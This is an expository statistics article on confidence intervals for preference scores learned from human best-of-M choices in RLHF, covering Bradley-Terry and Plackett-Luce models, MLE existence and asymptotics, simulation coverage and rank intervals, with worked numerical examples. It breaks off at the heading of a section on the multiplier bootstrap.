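# Confidence intervals for preference scores learned from best-of-M human choices in RLHF

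## Choices, scores and reward models: the background

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its output. Raters compare several responses to the same prompt and pick the best one, a statistical model converts the picks into numerical scores, and the language model is then trained further to produce responses that score well. The scores are estimates from a finite number of picks, so a second batch of raters would have led to slightly different numbers. A confidence interval is a range around such an estimate, calculated by a method that should capture the true value in a stated share of cases, usually 95%. These methods predate RLHF and rely on conditions that RLHF data do not always meet.

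### The pipeline

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), starts from a language model that its developers have already fine-tuned on good written answers. The developers first have the model write several responses to a prompt and ask a rater to choose the best. People find choosing much easier than writing an ideal answer. Choosing also works better than rating each response. In an earlier version of the work in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but good raters used the scale differently and the ratings drifted as the language model changed. The researchers settled on a choice among four responses, which spreads the effort of reading the prompt over more options. The screen below pairs their instruction for one task with a made-up text.

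> Choose the most positive and happy continuation.
>
> *Nora unlocked the shop for the first time since the flood and*
>
> A. found the shelves dry, the lights working and her neighbours waiting with cake.
>
> B. smiled, because the old clock over the counter was still ticking.
>
> C. began to carry the chairs back inside.
>
> D. stood in the doorway, unable to take another step.
>
> Best: ○ A  ○ B  ○ C  ○ D

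Suppose the rater clicks A. The record contains the prompt, the four responses and the letter A, with no ranking of B, C and D.

Next comes the reward model, a function $r(x, y)$ that gives a number to response $y$ for prompt $x$. Developers usually build it from a pretrained language model by replacing the output layer with one that returns a single number, and they adjust its parameters until the responses that raters picked tend to get the higher numbers. Finally they optimise the language model itself. Writing $\pi$ for the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the model before this step, they look for the $\pi$ that maximises

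$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The KL term measures how far the model's distribution over responses has moved from where it began, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalises that movement. Optimisation shifts the model towards responses with a high $r$, including those where $r$ is high by mistake. This is the main practical reason to want to know how precisely the choices determine $r$.

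### From picks to scores

Give each item $i$ a preference score $\theta_i$. For a choice between two items, Bradley and Terry proposed in 1952 that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) \;=\; \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}} \;=\; \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}.$$

Equal scores give an even chance, and the log-odds that $i$ wins are exactly $\theta_i-\theta_j$. For a larger choice set $A$ the probability that $i$ is the top choice has the same shape:

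$$P(i \mid A) \;=\; \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_{k\in A} e^{\theta_k}}.$$

Suppose the four continuations about Nora have scores half a point apart.

| Response | Score $\theta$ | $e^{\theta}$ | Chance of being the top choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.455 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.276 |
| C | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.167 |
| D | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.102 |

Some studies ask for a full ranking. The formula for that case, which Fan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Spectral Ranking Inferences based on General Multiway Comparisons*, trace to Plackett's work of 1975, treats a ranking of $M$ items as $M-1$ top choices in a row. The rater picks the best of all $M$, then the best of those left over, and so on:

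$$P(i_1 \succ i_2 \succ \cdots \succ i_M) \;=\; \prod_{j=1}^{M-1} \frac{e^{\theta_{i_j}}}{\sum_{k=j}^{M} e^{\theta_{i_k}}}.$$

Under the Plackett-Luce model, the scores above give the order A, B, C, D a probability of 0.455 × 0.506 × 0.622, or about 0.14, compared with 0.04 if all four scores were equal. A top choice gives only the first factor of this product, so it carries less information than a ranking of the same four responses.

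A separate $\theta$ for every item works when the items are few and fixed, like films or sports teams. But a language model keeps producing new responses, and most of them appear only once. The economist Daniel McFadden addressed the same problem in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972). As Rodríguez explains in *The Conditional Logit Model*, McFadden made the score of an alternative a function of its characteristics, $\theta_j = z_j^\top\gamma$, where $z_j$ might hold the price and travel time of a train or bus and $\gamma$ the weights that people give to them. With an estimate of $\gamma$, one can score an alternative that nobody has yet chosen or rejected. A reward model has the same structure, but a neural network extracts the features from the prompt and the response. If only the last, linear layer is trained and the choices are between pairs, fitting the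 model is an ordinary logistic regression on differences of features.

### A score plus noise

The exponentials in these formulas look arbitrary, but they follow from a simple picture of how a person chooses. Suppose the rater's impression of response $i$ is its score plus a random disturbance,

$$U_i = \theta_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

and the rater picks the response with the largest $U_i$. Let the disturbances be independent and let each follow the standard Gumbel distribution, for which $P(\varepsilon \le u) = \exp(-e^{-u})$. Its curve has one hump and a longer tail on the right, with a standard deviation of about 1.28.

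To find the chance that $i$ wins, first hold $U_i$ at some value $u$. The other impressions are independent, so the chance that all of them fall below $u$ is a product:

$$\prod_{k\neq i}\exp\!\big(-e^{-(u-\theta_k)}\big) \;=\; \exp\!\Big(-e^{-u}\sum_{k\neq i}e^{\theta_k}\Big).$$

Now weight this by the density of $U_i$ at $u$, which is $e^{\theta_i-u}\exp(-e^{\theta_i-u})$, and integrate over all $u$. The two exponentials combine, because the density supplies exactly the term that the sum lacks. With $S=\sum_{k\in A} e^{\theta_k}$ and the substitution $t=e^{-u}$,

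$$P(i\mid A) \;=\; \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{\theta_i}e^{-u}\exp(-e^{-u}S)\,du \;=\; e^{\theta_i}\int_0^\infty e^{-tS}\,dt \;=\; \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{S}.$$

*Spatially Structured Regression for Non-conformable Spaces* (2024) sets up the same integral. Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, avoids it by using the fact that the largest of several independent Gumbel variables is also a Gumbel variable, centred at $\log\sum e^{\theta_k}$. A choice among four then reduces to a comparison between $i$ and the best of the other three, and the two-item formula gives the probability. If the rater sorts all the impressions instead of reporting the largest, their order follows the Plackett-Luce ranking formula. Li, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking*, credit this 1977 result to Yellott.

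McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, also states the converse, that among independent disturbances with a common distribution, only the Gumbel produces the formula. (McFadden called it Weibull, a name statisticians now use for a related distribution.) Normal disturbances, which the psychologist Thurstone used in 1927, lead to the probit model. Its results are usually very similar, but it has no convenient closed formula for more than two alternatives.

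The disturbance can represent either one person's wavering from moment to moment or the variation in fixed tastes across a population from which each rater is drawn at random. McFadden notes that these two interpretations are formally equivalent. However, the population interpretation requires a new person for every choice, and a rater who works through fifty screens brings the same tastes to each one.

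Dividing one top-choice probability by another gives

$$\frac{P(i\mid A)}{P(j\mid A)} \;=\; e^{\theta_i-\theta_j},$$

and nothing about the other items survives on the right-hand side. A is 1.65 times as likely a pick as B with C and D on the screen, and 1.65 times as likely without them. This property is the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Luce took the opposite route in 1959: he laid it down as an axiom and derived the formula from it. IIA is very convenient for estimation, because picks from a screen of four, a screen of two and a screen of nine all bear on the same difference $\theta_i-\theta_j$, and an analyst can pool them. It is also a real restriction on behaviour, and near-identical responses on one screen can break it.

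### What choices cannot reveal

Add the same constant $c$ to every score. The factor $e^c$ then appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and cancels:

$$\frac{e^{\theta_i+c}}{\sum_k e^{\theta_k+c}} \;=\; \frac{e^c e^{\theta_i}}{e^c\sum_k e^{\theta_k}} \;=\; P(i\mid A).$$

Scores of 1.0, 0.5, 0.0 and −0.5 therefore predict the same choices as scores of 101, 100.5, 100 and 99.5, and no number of choices could distinguish them. For a reward model, choices leave even more undetermined. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduces a method for training the language model on choices without a separate reward model, points out that two reward functions give identical choice probabilities whenever they differ only by a function of the prompt. Raters only compare responses to the same prompt, so their choices give no direct evidence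 on whether a good answer to one question deserves a higher reward than a good answer to another. Only the assumed form of the reward function $r$ links rewards across prompts.

"The score of A is 1.0, give or take 0.3" therefore has no meaning until someone fixes the additive constant. A confidence interval can be for a difference, such as $\theta_A-\theta_B$, or for a score after a normalisation, such as setting the average to zero. The documentation of the R package *PlackettLuce* gives an example using Netflix users' rankings of four films. The software sets the score of *Mean Girls* to 0 and reports no standard error for it. *Beverly Hills Cop* gets 0.671 with a standard error of 0.075, *The Mummy Returns* gets −0.314 and *Mission: Impossible II* gets −0.431. All three numbers are differences from *Mean Girls*. With *The Mummy Returns* as the reference, the same rankings would give *Beverly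 Hills Cop* a score of 0.985.

Reward models in RLHF also need a normalisation. Ziegler and colleagues normalised theirs to have mean 0 and variance 1 over responses from the original language model. According to Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which reconstructs their code, the program does this by multiplying the reward by a gain and adding a bias. The bias is harmless for the reasons just given, but the gain matters if the output is still to be read as a preference score, because it changes the choice probabilities. Doubling the four scores for the Nora screen, for example, would raise A's chance from 0.46 to 0.64. The choice formula sets the unit of measurement by fixing the spread of the Gumbel noise, so anyone who rescales the reward has to rescale its interval by the same gain.

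### Likelihood, intervals and coverage

Imagine that 100 raters see the Nora screen, and that 45 pick A, 28 pick B, 17 pick C and 10 pick D. For any candidate set of scores, the choice formula gives each response a probability, and the probability of the whole record is

$$L(\theta) \;=\; P(A)^{45}\,P(B)^{28}\,P(C)^{17}\,P(D)^{10}.$$

The likelihood is the probability of the observed picks as a function of the scores. The maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) is the set of scores that maximizes it. For a single screen, the best fit reproduces the observed shares, so the estimated difference between A and B is $\log(45/28) = 0.47$. The true difference in the made-up example was 0.5.

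Another 100 raters might have split 41 to 31, and the estimate would have been 0.28. The standard error is the typical size of this variation from sample to sample. It is smaller when the likelihood has a sharp peak, because only a narrow range of scores then fits the picks well. Statisticians call the expected sharpness the Fisher information, and its inverse gives the variance of the MLE in large samples. (Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the likelihood, which is why *Mean Girls* had no standard error.) Here the standard error of the difference between A and B is $\sqrt{1/45+1/28} = 0.24$. For C and D, which fewer raters picked, it is 0.40.

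In large samples the MLE is approximately normally distributed around the true value. A normal variable lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time, so the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For A against B, the interval runs from just above 0 to 0.95, so the hundred picks are barely enough to establish that A is the better response. For *Beverly Hills Cop* against *Mean Girls*, it runs from 0.52 to 0.82, which corresponds to a probability between 0.63 and 0.69 that a user choosing between the two films prefers *Beverly Hills Cop*.

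The 95% describes the method, not any particular interval. If a thousand research teams each recruited 100 new raters for the Nora screen and computed an interval for the difference between A and B, about 950 of the intervals should contain the true difference of 0.5. The share that actually do is called the coverage. A nominal 95% interval with 70% coverage is too narrow, but a team cannot tell this from its own interval alone. Researchers usually check coverage by simulation, where they set the true value themselves.

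Uncertainty about a score is different from the randomness of a single choice. Suppose 10,000 raters see the screen and split in the same proportions. The standard error for A against B drops from 0.24 to 0.024 and the interval shrinks to between 0.43 and 0.52, but the next rater will still pick something other than A more than half the time. More labels give a better estimate of how often people disagree, without reducing the disagreement. So raters can disagree often even when the scores are well estimated, and a reward difference can have a narrow interval even when the choice is close to a coin toss.

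Real RLHF data rarely have a hundred raters per screen. Ziegler and colleagues sent only 5% of their queries to more than one. The likelihood is then a product over thousands of different screens, each with its own prompt and responses, and the precision comes from pooling them through the shared parameters of the reward model. Liu and colleagues give the general result for $n$ comparisons,

$$\sqrt{n}\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*) \;\to\; N\big(0,\; I(\theta^*)^{-1}\big),$$

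where $\hat\theta$ is the MLE, $\theta^*$ the truth after a normalisation, and $I$ the Fisher information per comparison. A comparison with a nearly certain outcome adds almost nothing to $I$, and one between evenly matched responses adds the most for a given difference in their features.

The standard intervals rest on three assumptions. First, the choices must be independent. Otherwise the likelihood is not a simple product, and the intervals treat fifty picks by one rater as if they came from fifty people. Second, preferences must be stable, so that the same scores underlie every pick, regardless of who makes it or when. Third, the choice model must be correct, meaning that some parameter values must reproduce raters' actual choice probabilities. If none do, more data will narrow the interval around a number that may not be the one of interest. Liu and colleagues describe valid inference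 with differing raters and adaptively chosen comparisons as still largely an open problem.

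## Scores for a fixed set of items judged by best-of-M choices

The theory of confidence intervals is most complete for items that appear repeatedly, so that each can have its own score. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a leaderboard, where each language model is one item and raters compare two models' responses to the same prompt. *Ranking Inferences Based on the Top Choice of Multiway Comparisons* (Fan, Lou and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 2025) develops the theory for top choices from larger sets.

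Their design has $n$ items with true scores $\theta^*_1,\dots,\theta^*_n$. Every possible set of $M$ items enters the study with the same probability $p$, independently of the other sets, and raters judge each set that enters $L$ times. An item belongs to $\binom{n-1}{M-1}$ possible sets, so the expected number of judgments that include it is

$$\bar N \;=\; \binom{n-1}{M-1}\,p\,L.$$

With 60 items, sets of three, $p=0.03$ and $L=20$, this comes to 1,711 × 0.03 × 20, or about 1,027 judgments per item.

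### The likelihood and its derivatives

Number the judgments $l=1,2,\dots$ and let $A_l$ be the choice set and $c_l$ the top choice in judgment $l$. The log-likelihood adds up the logarithms of the choice probabilities:

$$\ell(\theta) \;=\; \sum_l \Big[\,\theta_{c_l} - \log\!\sum_{k\in A_l} e^{\theta_k}\Big].$$

Write $P_l(m)$ for the model's probability that item $m$ is the top choice from $A_l$. Differentiating with respect to $\theta_m$ gives

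$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial\theta_m} \;=\; \sum_{l:\,m\in A_l}\big(\mathbf 1\{c_l=m\}-P_l(m)\big),$$

which is the number of times raters picked $m$ minus the number of picks that the scores predict. The MLE makes this difference zero for every item at once. Han and Xu (2023), in *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-Based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model*, obtain the same equations when the choice sets differ in size.

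The second derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial\theta_m^2} = -\!\!\sum_{l:\,m\in A_l}\! P_l(m)\big(1-P_l(m)\big),\qquad \frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial\theta_m\,\partial\theta_k} = \!\!\sum_{l:\,m,k\in A_l}\!\! P_l(m)\,P_l(k).$$

Neither contains $c_l$. For top choices the curvature therefore depends only on the scores and on which sets the raters saw, and reversing its sign gives the Fisher information without any averaging over outcomes. (With full rankings it does depend on the outcomes, which is one reason why Fan and Han and their co-authors find top choices easier to analyse.)

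The product $P(1-P)$ also explains why papers on this topic commonly assume that the gap between the highest and lowest scores stays below a fixed limit as $n$ grows. The product is 0.25 for two evenly matched items but 0.0066 for two items five points apart, so measuring the second pair's difference with the same precision takes about 38 times as many judgments. Fan and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that a quick screening round would remove obvious winners and losers.

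### Three items and 100 judgments

Suppose raters see items A, B and C together 100 times and pick A 50 times, B 30 times and C 20 times. The fitted choice probabilities equal the observed shares, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the estimated score of A minus that of B is $\ln(50/30)=0.511$.

The information matrix, with rows and columns in the order A, B, C, is

$$100\begin{pmatrix}0.25&-0.15&-0.10\\-0.15&0.21&-0.06\\-0.10&-0.06&0.16\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}25&-15&-10\\-15&21&-6\\-10&-6&16\end{pmatrix}.$$

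Every row sums to zero, because adding a constant to all three scores changes nothing, and so the matrix has no ordinary inverse. Setting the score of C to 0 removes the last row and column. The remaining two-by-two block has the inverse

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.070&0.050\\0.050&0.083\end{pmatrix},$$

whose diagonal holds the variances of A and B relative to C. The variance of A minus B is 0.070 + 0.083 − 2 × 0.050 = 0.053. The shortcut from the Nora screen, $1/50+1/30$, gives the same number, but it works only when all the judgments use a single choice set.

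| Difference | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A − B | 0.511 | 0.231 | 0.058 to 0.963 |
| A − C | 0.916 | 0.265 | 0.398 to 1.435 |
| B − C | 0.405 | 0.289 | −0.160 to 0.971 |

In odds, the first interval means that raters pick A between 1.06 and 2.62 times as often as B. The interval for B and C includes zero, so we can't tell from these 100 judgments whether people prefer B or C. Each interval has 95% coverage on its own, but the chance that all three contain their true values is lower.

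The width of an interval for a single score depends on the normalisation. With C as the reference, A's standard error is 0.265. If the three scores sum to zero instead, it is 0.135, because the average of the three items is a steadier reference point than C. The differences between scores and their intervals are the same either way.

### Overlapping choice sets

Suppose a second screen shows B, C and a new item D, and in 100 judgments raters pick B 45 times, C 35 times and D 20 times. Nobody has compared A with D, but under IIA the fit can compare them through B and C, which appear on both screens. On the first screen raters picked A as often as B and C together, 50 times against 50. On the second they picked D a quarter as often as B and C together, 20 times against 80. The fitted $e^{\theta_A}$ is therefore four times $e^{\theta_D}$, so $\theta_A$ exceeds $\theta_D$ by $\ln 4=1.386$. The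 variance of this difference is $1/50+1/50+1/20+1/80=0.1025$, and the interval runs from 0.76 to 2.01.

The extra screen also makes the old comparisons more precise. B now has 75 picks and C has 55, and the standard error of their difference falls from 0.289 to 0.178. The standard error for A and B also falls slightly, from 0.231 to 0.214, although A does not appear on the new screen.

With more sets in more complicated arrangements, there is usually no closed formula for the MLE, and a computer has to find it step by step. Han and Xu use an algorithm that David Hunter published in 2004. Write $w_m=e^{\theta_m}$, start with all weights equal, and repeat

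$$w_m \;\leftarrow\; \frac{\text{number of picks of } m}{\sum_{l:\,m\in A_l} 1\big/\sum_{k\in A_l} w_k}.$$

In the two-screen example, the ratio of A's weight to D's is 2.5 after one round, then 3.38, 3.76 and 3.91, converging to 4. The algorithm can't get stuck at a lower peak, because every local maximum of the log-likelihood is also a global maximum. Fang and colleagues also describe a method by Maystre and Grossglauser, which treats the same equations as the balance of flows in a random walk between items. This method repeatedly solves for the walk's long-run distribution and updates its rates, and it also converges to the MLE.

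### When no finite estimate exists

Suppose the 100 raters had split 60, 40 and 0 among A, B and C. Lowering C's score always raises the likelihood, so the estimate for C diverges to minus infinity, and the formula for its standard error divides by zero.

The same problem can affect a whole group of items, which is harder to spot than a single item that was never picked. Suppose the items fall into two groups, and the rater picked an item from group one whenever a choice set contained items from both. Adding a constant $t > 0$ to every score in group one doesn't change the probabilities of choices within a group, but it makes every observed choice from a mixed set more probable, so the likelihood keeps rising with $t$.

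For pairwise comparisons, Ford proved in 1957 that a finite and unique MLE exists exactly when the comparison graph is strongly connected. This graph has an arrow from each losing item to the item that beat it, and it is strongly connected if one can follow the arrows from any item to any other. Hunter extended the result to the Plackett-Luce model, and *ChoiceRank* (2016), which estimates preferences from traffic in networks, contains a proof for choices from sets. The condition is the same for all the usual normalisations, according to *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022).

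It is a condition on the outcomes as well as on the design. A plan can link every item to every other through a chain of shared choice sets and still produce no finite estimate, and, as *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) emphasises, one can check Ford's condition only after the judgments are in. Before that, one can only bound the risk. For pairs, *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) contains a simple bound: if the design links all the items and each pair in it receives at least $L$ judgments, the chance that no finite MLE exists is at most

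$$n(n-1)\Big(\frac{\kappa}{1+\kappa}\Big)^{L},$$

where $\kappa$ is the largest $e^{\theta}$ divided by the smallest. Take ten items whose scores span two points. With 100 judgments per pair the bound is below 0.0003. With 20 it is above 1 and therefore useless, though the real risk may be small, since the bound comes from requiring each item to win at least once against every opponent it meets.

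In one set of simulations by Han and Xu, the top-choice MLE did not exist in 3 of 300 runs, while estimates from the top two places or from full rankings always existed. They left those 3 runs out of their averages, and in an analysis of Hong Kong horse races they removed horses that had won or lost every race. Removing such items is common and hard to avoid, but it selects items by their results, and the usual standard errors don't account for that selection. The alternative is to penalise large scores, which guarantees finite estimates for any outcomes. The penalty also pulls the scores towards each other, so an interval around a penalised estimate is slightly off-centre.

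### How fast the error shrinks

Theorem 1 of Fan and colleagues bounds the error of the MLE $\hat\theta$ when the scores sum to zero. If $p$ is at least of the order of some power of $\log n$ divided by $\binom{n-1}{M-1}$, then

$$\frac1n\sum_{m=1}^n(\hat\theta_m-\theta_m^*)^2 \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\bar N},\qquad \max_m\,(\hat\theta_m-\theta_m^*)^2 \;\lesssim\; \frac{\log n}{\bar N}.$$

The symbol $\lesssim$ means "at most a constant times". The average squared error falls in inverse proportion to the number of judgments that include an item, so halving the typical error takes four times as many judgments. The worst error among all $n$ items is larger, but only by a logarithmic factor, which grows very slowly. Apart from that factor, no method could do better in general, because an item's score affects only the judgments that include it. Full rankings give the same rate with a smaller constant.

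The condition on $p$ requires each item to appear in at least some power of $\log n$ different choice sets. If items appeared in fewer than about $\log n$ sets on average, some would probably appear in none.

In simulations with 60 items shown in sets of three, and 200 repetitions at each setting, the errors grew in proportion to the predicted rate. But Theorem 1 is not enough to construct a confidence interval, because its constant is unknown and an interval requires the distribution of the error.

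### From one item's picks to an interval

Theorem 2 supplies it, by way of an approximation that treats each item almost as if it were alone. Fix item $m$ and pretend that the scores of all the other items are known. Let $S_m$ be the observed minus the expected picks of $m$ at the true scores, and $I_m$ the information about its score:

$$S_m=\sum_{l:\,m\in A_l}\big(\mathbf 1\{c_l=m\}-P_l(m)\big),\qquad I_m=\sum_{l:\,m\in A_l}P_l(m)\big(1-P_l(m)\big).$$

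The MLE makes the expected number of picks equal the observed number. Near the truth, raising $\theta_m$ by a small amount raises the expected picks by about $I_m$ times that amount, so a surplus of $S_m$ observed picks moves the estimate up by about $S_m/I_m$. If raters picked an item 12 more times than expected from its true score, and $I_m$ is 100, the estimate will be about 0.12 too high.

The terms of $S_m$ are independent with mean zero, and their variances add up to $I_m$, so $S_m/I_m$ has variance $1/I_m$. By the central limit theorem, $S_m/\sqrt{I_m}$ is approximately standard normal when there are many judgments.

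In reality the other scores are estimates too, computed from the same judgments. The theorem puts everything that the approximation ignores into a remainder $\delta_m$,

$$\hat\theta_m-\theta_m^* \;=\; \frac{S_m}{I_m}+\delta_m,$$

and shows that even the largest of the $n$ remainders is small compared with $1/\sqrt{\bar N}$, the size of the main term. It follows that

$$\sqrt{I_m}\,\big(\hat\theta_m-\theta_m^*\big)\;\to\;N(0,1).$$

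The result still holds when $I_m$ is calculated from the estimated scores, so the researcher can compute the interval $\hat\theta_m\pm1.96/\sqrt{I_m}$. The standard error for the difference between two items is $\sqrt{1/I_m+1/I_k}$. $L$ can be as low as 1.

Most of the work in the proof is bounding the remainder, which is difficult because item $m$'s own judgments influence the estimates of all the other items. The method comes from *Uncertainty quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model* (Gao, Shen and Zhang, 2021), which proved the corresponding result for pairs. It compares the estimates with those from a hypothetical fit without $m$'s data, which are almost the same but independent of $m$'s judgments. The proof has to leave out two items at a time because leaving out one gives too rough a bound.

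The short formula overstates the standard error in the three-item example. With $I_A=25$ and $I_B=21$, it gives a standard error of $\sqrt{1/25+1/21}=0.296$ for A minus B. The correct value is 0.231, so the interval would be 28% too wide.

An electrical analogy helps explain the failure. Han, Luo and Xu (2026) use it for pairs in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, and it also applies to top choices because the information matrix has the same structure. In the analogy, a wire connects every two items that share a choice set, and its conductance is the sum of $P_l(m)P_l(k)$ over their common judgments. The variance of the estimated difference between two items is then the electrical resistance between them, counting all paths the current could take. In the example, the wire from A to B has conductance 15. The path through C has two wires in series, with conductances 10 and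 6, which are equivalent to one wire of conductance 3.75. The total conductance is 18.75, so the resistance is 1/18.75 = 0.053, as before.

$I_A$ and $I_B$ are the total conductances of the wires that end at A and at B. In a large, well-mixed network, current leaves A through dozens of wires, spreads out, and reaches B through dozens of others. Nearly all the resistance is then near A and B, so $1/I_A+1/I_B$ is a good approximation. With three items, however, most of the current flows directly along the wire from A to B, which the formula counts in both $I_A$ and $I_B$.

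For this reason, Han and Xu require a design in which the share of an item's judgments that also include any one other item shrinks towards zero. The share is 100% in the three-item example and averages 2/59, or 3.4%, with 60 items in random sets of three. A researcher comparing half a dozen language models should therefore invert the whole information matrix, which is easy at that size.

### Which designs the theory covers

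Results for pairwise comparisons have gradually required fewer of the pairs to be compared. Simons and Yao proved in 1999 that the MLE is asymptotically normal when every item is compared with every other. Han, Ye, Tan and Chen showed in 2020 that a random selection of the pairs is enough, provided it is still fairly dense. Gao and colleagues then lowered the required density to near the minimum at which the comparison graph is connected.

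| Result | Choice sets | What the design must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Simons and Yao | Pairs | Every pair takes part |
| Han, Ye, Tan and Chen | Pairs | Random pairs, $p\gtrsim(\log n)^{1/5}/n^{1/10}$ |
| Gao and colleagues | Pairs | Random pairs, $p$ well above $(\log n)^{1.5}/n$ |
| Fan and colleagues | One fixed size $M$ | Random sets, $p\gtrsim$ a power of $\log n$, divided by $\binom{n-1}{M-1}$ |
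| Han and Xu | Mixed sizes up to a fixed maximum | Random or given sets, with limits on overlap and on differences in how often items appear |

Ignoring the unknown constants, the condition in the second row requires about 740 opponents per item for 1,000 items, and the condition in the third requires about 18. The comparison graph becomes disconnected below about 7 opponents per item. Liu, Fang and Lu's technique also works with very few opponents, but it requires more than about $n^2$ judgments for each pair compared, or a million for 1,000 items. Fan and colleagues call that "barely possible in practical applications".

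The proofs rely on these conditions, which can be far stricter than what the intervals need in practice. For evenly spread designs, Han and Xu's theorem requires more than $(\log n)^8$ judgments per item, which is about five million per item when there are 1,000 items. Their simulations used roughly 40,000 judgments in total for 1,000 items, and the intervals worked well.

Many real datasets were not built by sampling choice sets at random, though assuming so makes proofs easier. In their later work on spectral estimates, which come from the random-walk approach, Fan and colleagues treat the choice sets as fixed and allow them to vary in size and to be judged only once each. With suitable weights, their two-step estimate has the same large-sample variance as the MLE. For pairs, Han and colleagues prove normality of the estimated score difference between two chosen items on any fixed comparison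 graph, as long as the resistance between the items is not too small relative to the graph's overall connectivity.

All of these results are conditional on which sets the raters saw, and assume that this selection was unrelated to the scores. Fang and colleagues note that the two may be linked in real networks, as when tournament organisers match strong players with each other.

### Checking the intervals by simulation

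To test Theorem 2, Fan and colleagues simulated 60 items in sets of three, with $L$ equal to 5, 10 or 20 and $p$ equal to 0.008, 0.015 or 0.03. For each of the nine combinations, they drew true scores between 2 and 4, generated the picks, fitted the model, and recorded the standardised error of the first item, $\sqrt{I_1}(\hat\theta_1-\theta_1^*)$. They did this 500 times and compared the histogram of the errors with the standard normal curve. The histograms matched the curve well for all nine combinations, and best for larger $p$ and $L$.

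The nine settings differ greatly in how much data they provide about each item. In the sparsest, each item appears in about 14 choice sets and 68 judgments. If all the scores were equal, the standard error of an item's score would be 0.26, and a 95% interval would cover half of the two-point range from which the true scores were drawn. In the setting with the most data, each item has the 1,027 judgments from the earlier calculation, and the standard error is 0.07. The normal approximation can therefore be accurate even when the interval is too wide to be of much use.

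Han and Xu measured how often the intervals contained the true scores, using 300 simulated datasets for each of five item counts between 200 and 1,000. When sets of three to six items were drawn evenly, the nominal 95% intervals from top choices had coverage between 94.9% and 95.1%. When the items formed two communities and sets within a community were more common than mixed ones, coverage was between 94.3% and 94.9%.

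Han and Xu also looked for a design that would make the intervals fail. Of 300 items, 30 formed a small community, and the researchers kept adding judgments among those 30 only. The test used full rankings of five items. Coverage for the 30 items started near 95% and fell markedly as the data grew. Han and Xu attribute this to the other items, whose scores are less precise and whose errors affect, through the joint fit, estimates that are very precise according to the formula. In the electrical picture, the new judgments add many wires inside the community and none between it and the other 270 items. The new judgments provide information about how the 30 compare with each other but little about where the group stands overall. The one-item formula still counts every new judgment in $I_m$, so the interval becomes too narrow.

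## Ranking 100 jokes: confidence intervals for ranks

An item's rank is one plus the number of items with higher scores. Calling a joke the third funniest of 100 is therefore a claim about 99 score differences at once, and an interval for the joke's own score isn't enough to support it. Fan and colleagues extended their theory of top choices to such claims and tried it on a public collection of joke ratings.

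### Counting the differences that exclude zero

Estimated ranks are hard to study directly because they don't behave like estimated scores. If two items have nearly equal scores, their estimated ranks swap from sample to sample almost half the time, even with many judgments. A normal approximation can't describe these jumps between whole numbers. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (Chandra and Xie, 2025) cites a 2010 result by Hall and Miller that the ordinary bootstrap, which re-estimates the ranks on resampled data, also fails.

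Score differences are easier to handle. Suppose a researcher has an interval for $\theta_k-\theta_m$ for every item $k$ other than $m$. If the interval lies entirely above zero, $k$ ranks above $m$, and if it lies entirely below zero, $k$ ranks below. Counting both kinds gives an interval for the rank $r_m$ among $n$ items:

$$1+\#\{k:\text{interval above }0\}\;\le\; r_m\;\le\; n-\#\{k:\text{interval below }0\}.$$

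When every interval contains its true difference, all the signs are right and the rank interval must contain the true rank. This step involves no statistics, so it works with intervals from any method. *Differentially Private Statistical Inference for Rankings from Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) applies the same rule to estimates that protect the raters' privacy, and *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) applies it to language models. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calls two models "statistically resolved" when the interval for their difference excludes zero.

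A rank interval relies on all 99 intervals containing their true values, but about five of 99 ordinary 95% intervals miss on average. Rank intervals therefore need simultaneous intervals, which have the stated probability of all containing their true values at once.

The simplest way to get simultaneous confidence intervals is the Bonferroni method, which divides the permitted error equally among the intervals. In the example where 100 raters picked A 50 times, B 30 times and C 20 times, there are three pairwise differences. Each interval may therefore miss its true difference with probability 5%/3, which raises the multiplier of the standard error from 1.96 to 2.394.

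| Difference | Ordinary 95% interval | Simultaneous 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A − B | 0.058 to 0.963 | −0.042 to 1.064 |
| A − C | 0.398 to 1.435 | 0.283 to 1.550 |
| B − C | −0.160 to 0.971 | −0.286 to 1.097 |

Now only A and C are clearly different. The rank interval is 1 to 2 for A, 1 to 3 for B and 2 to 3 for C. The ordinary intervals would have put A in first place outright, but all three are correct at the same time only about 88% of the time. If the raters kept choosing in the same proportions, about 120 judgments would separate A from B, and about 290 would determine the whole ranking.

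### The multiplier bootstrap

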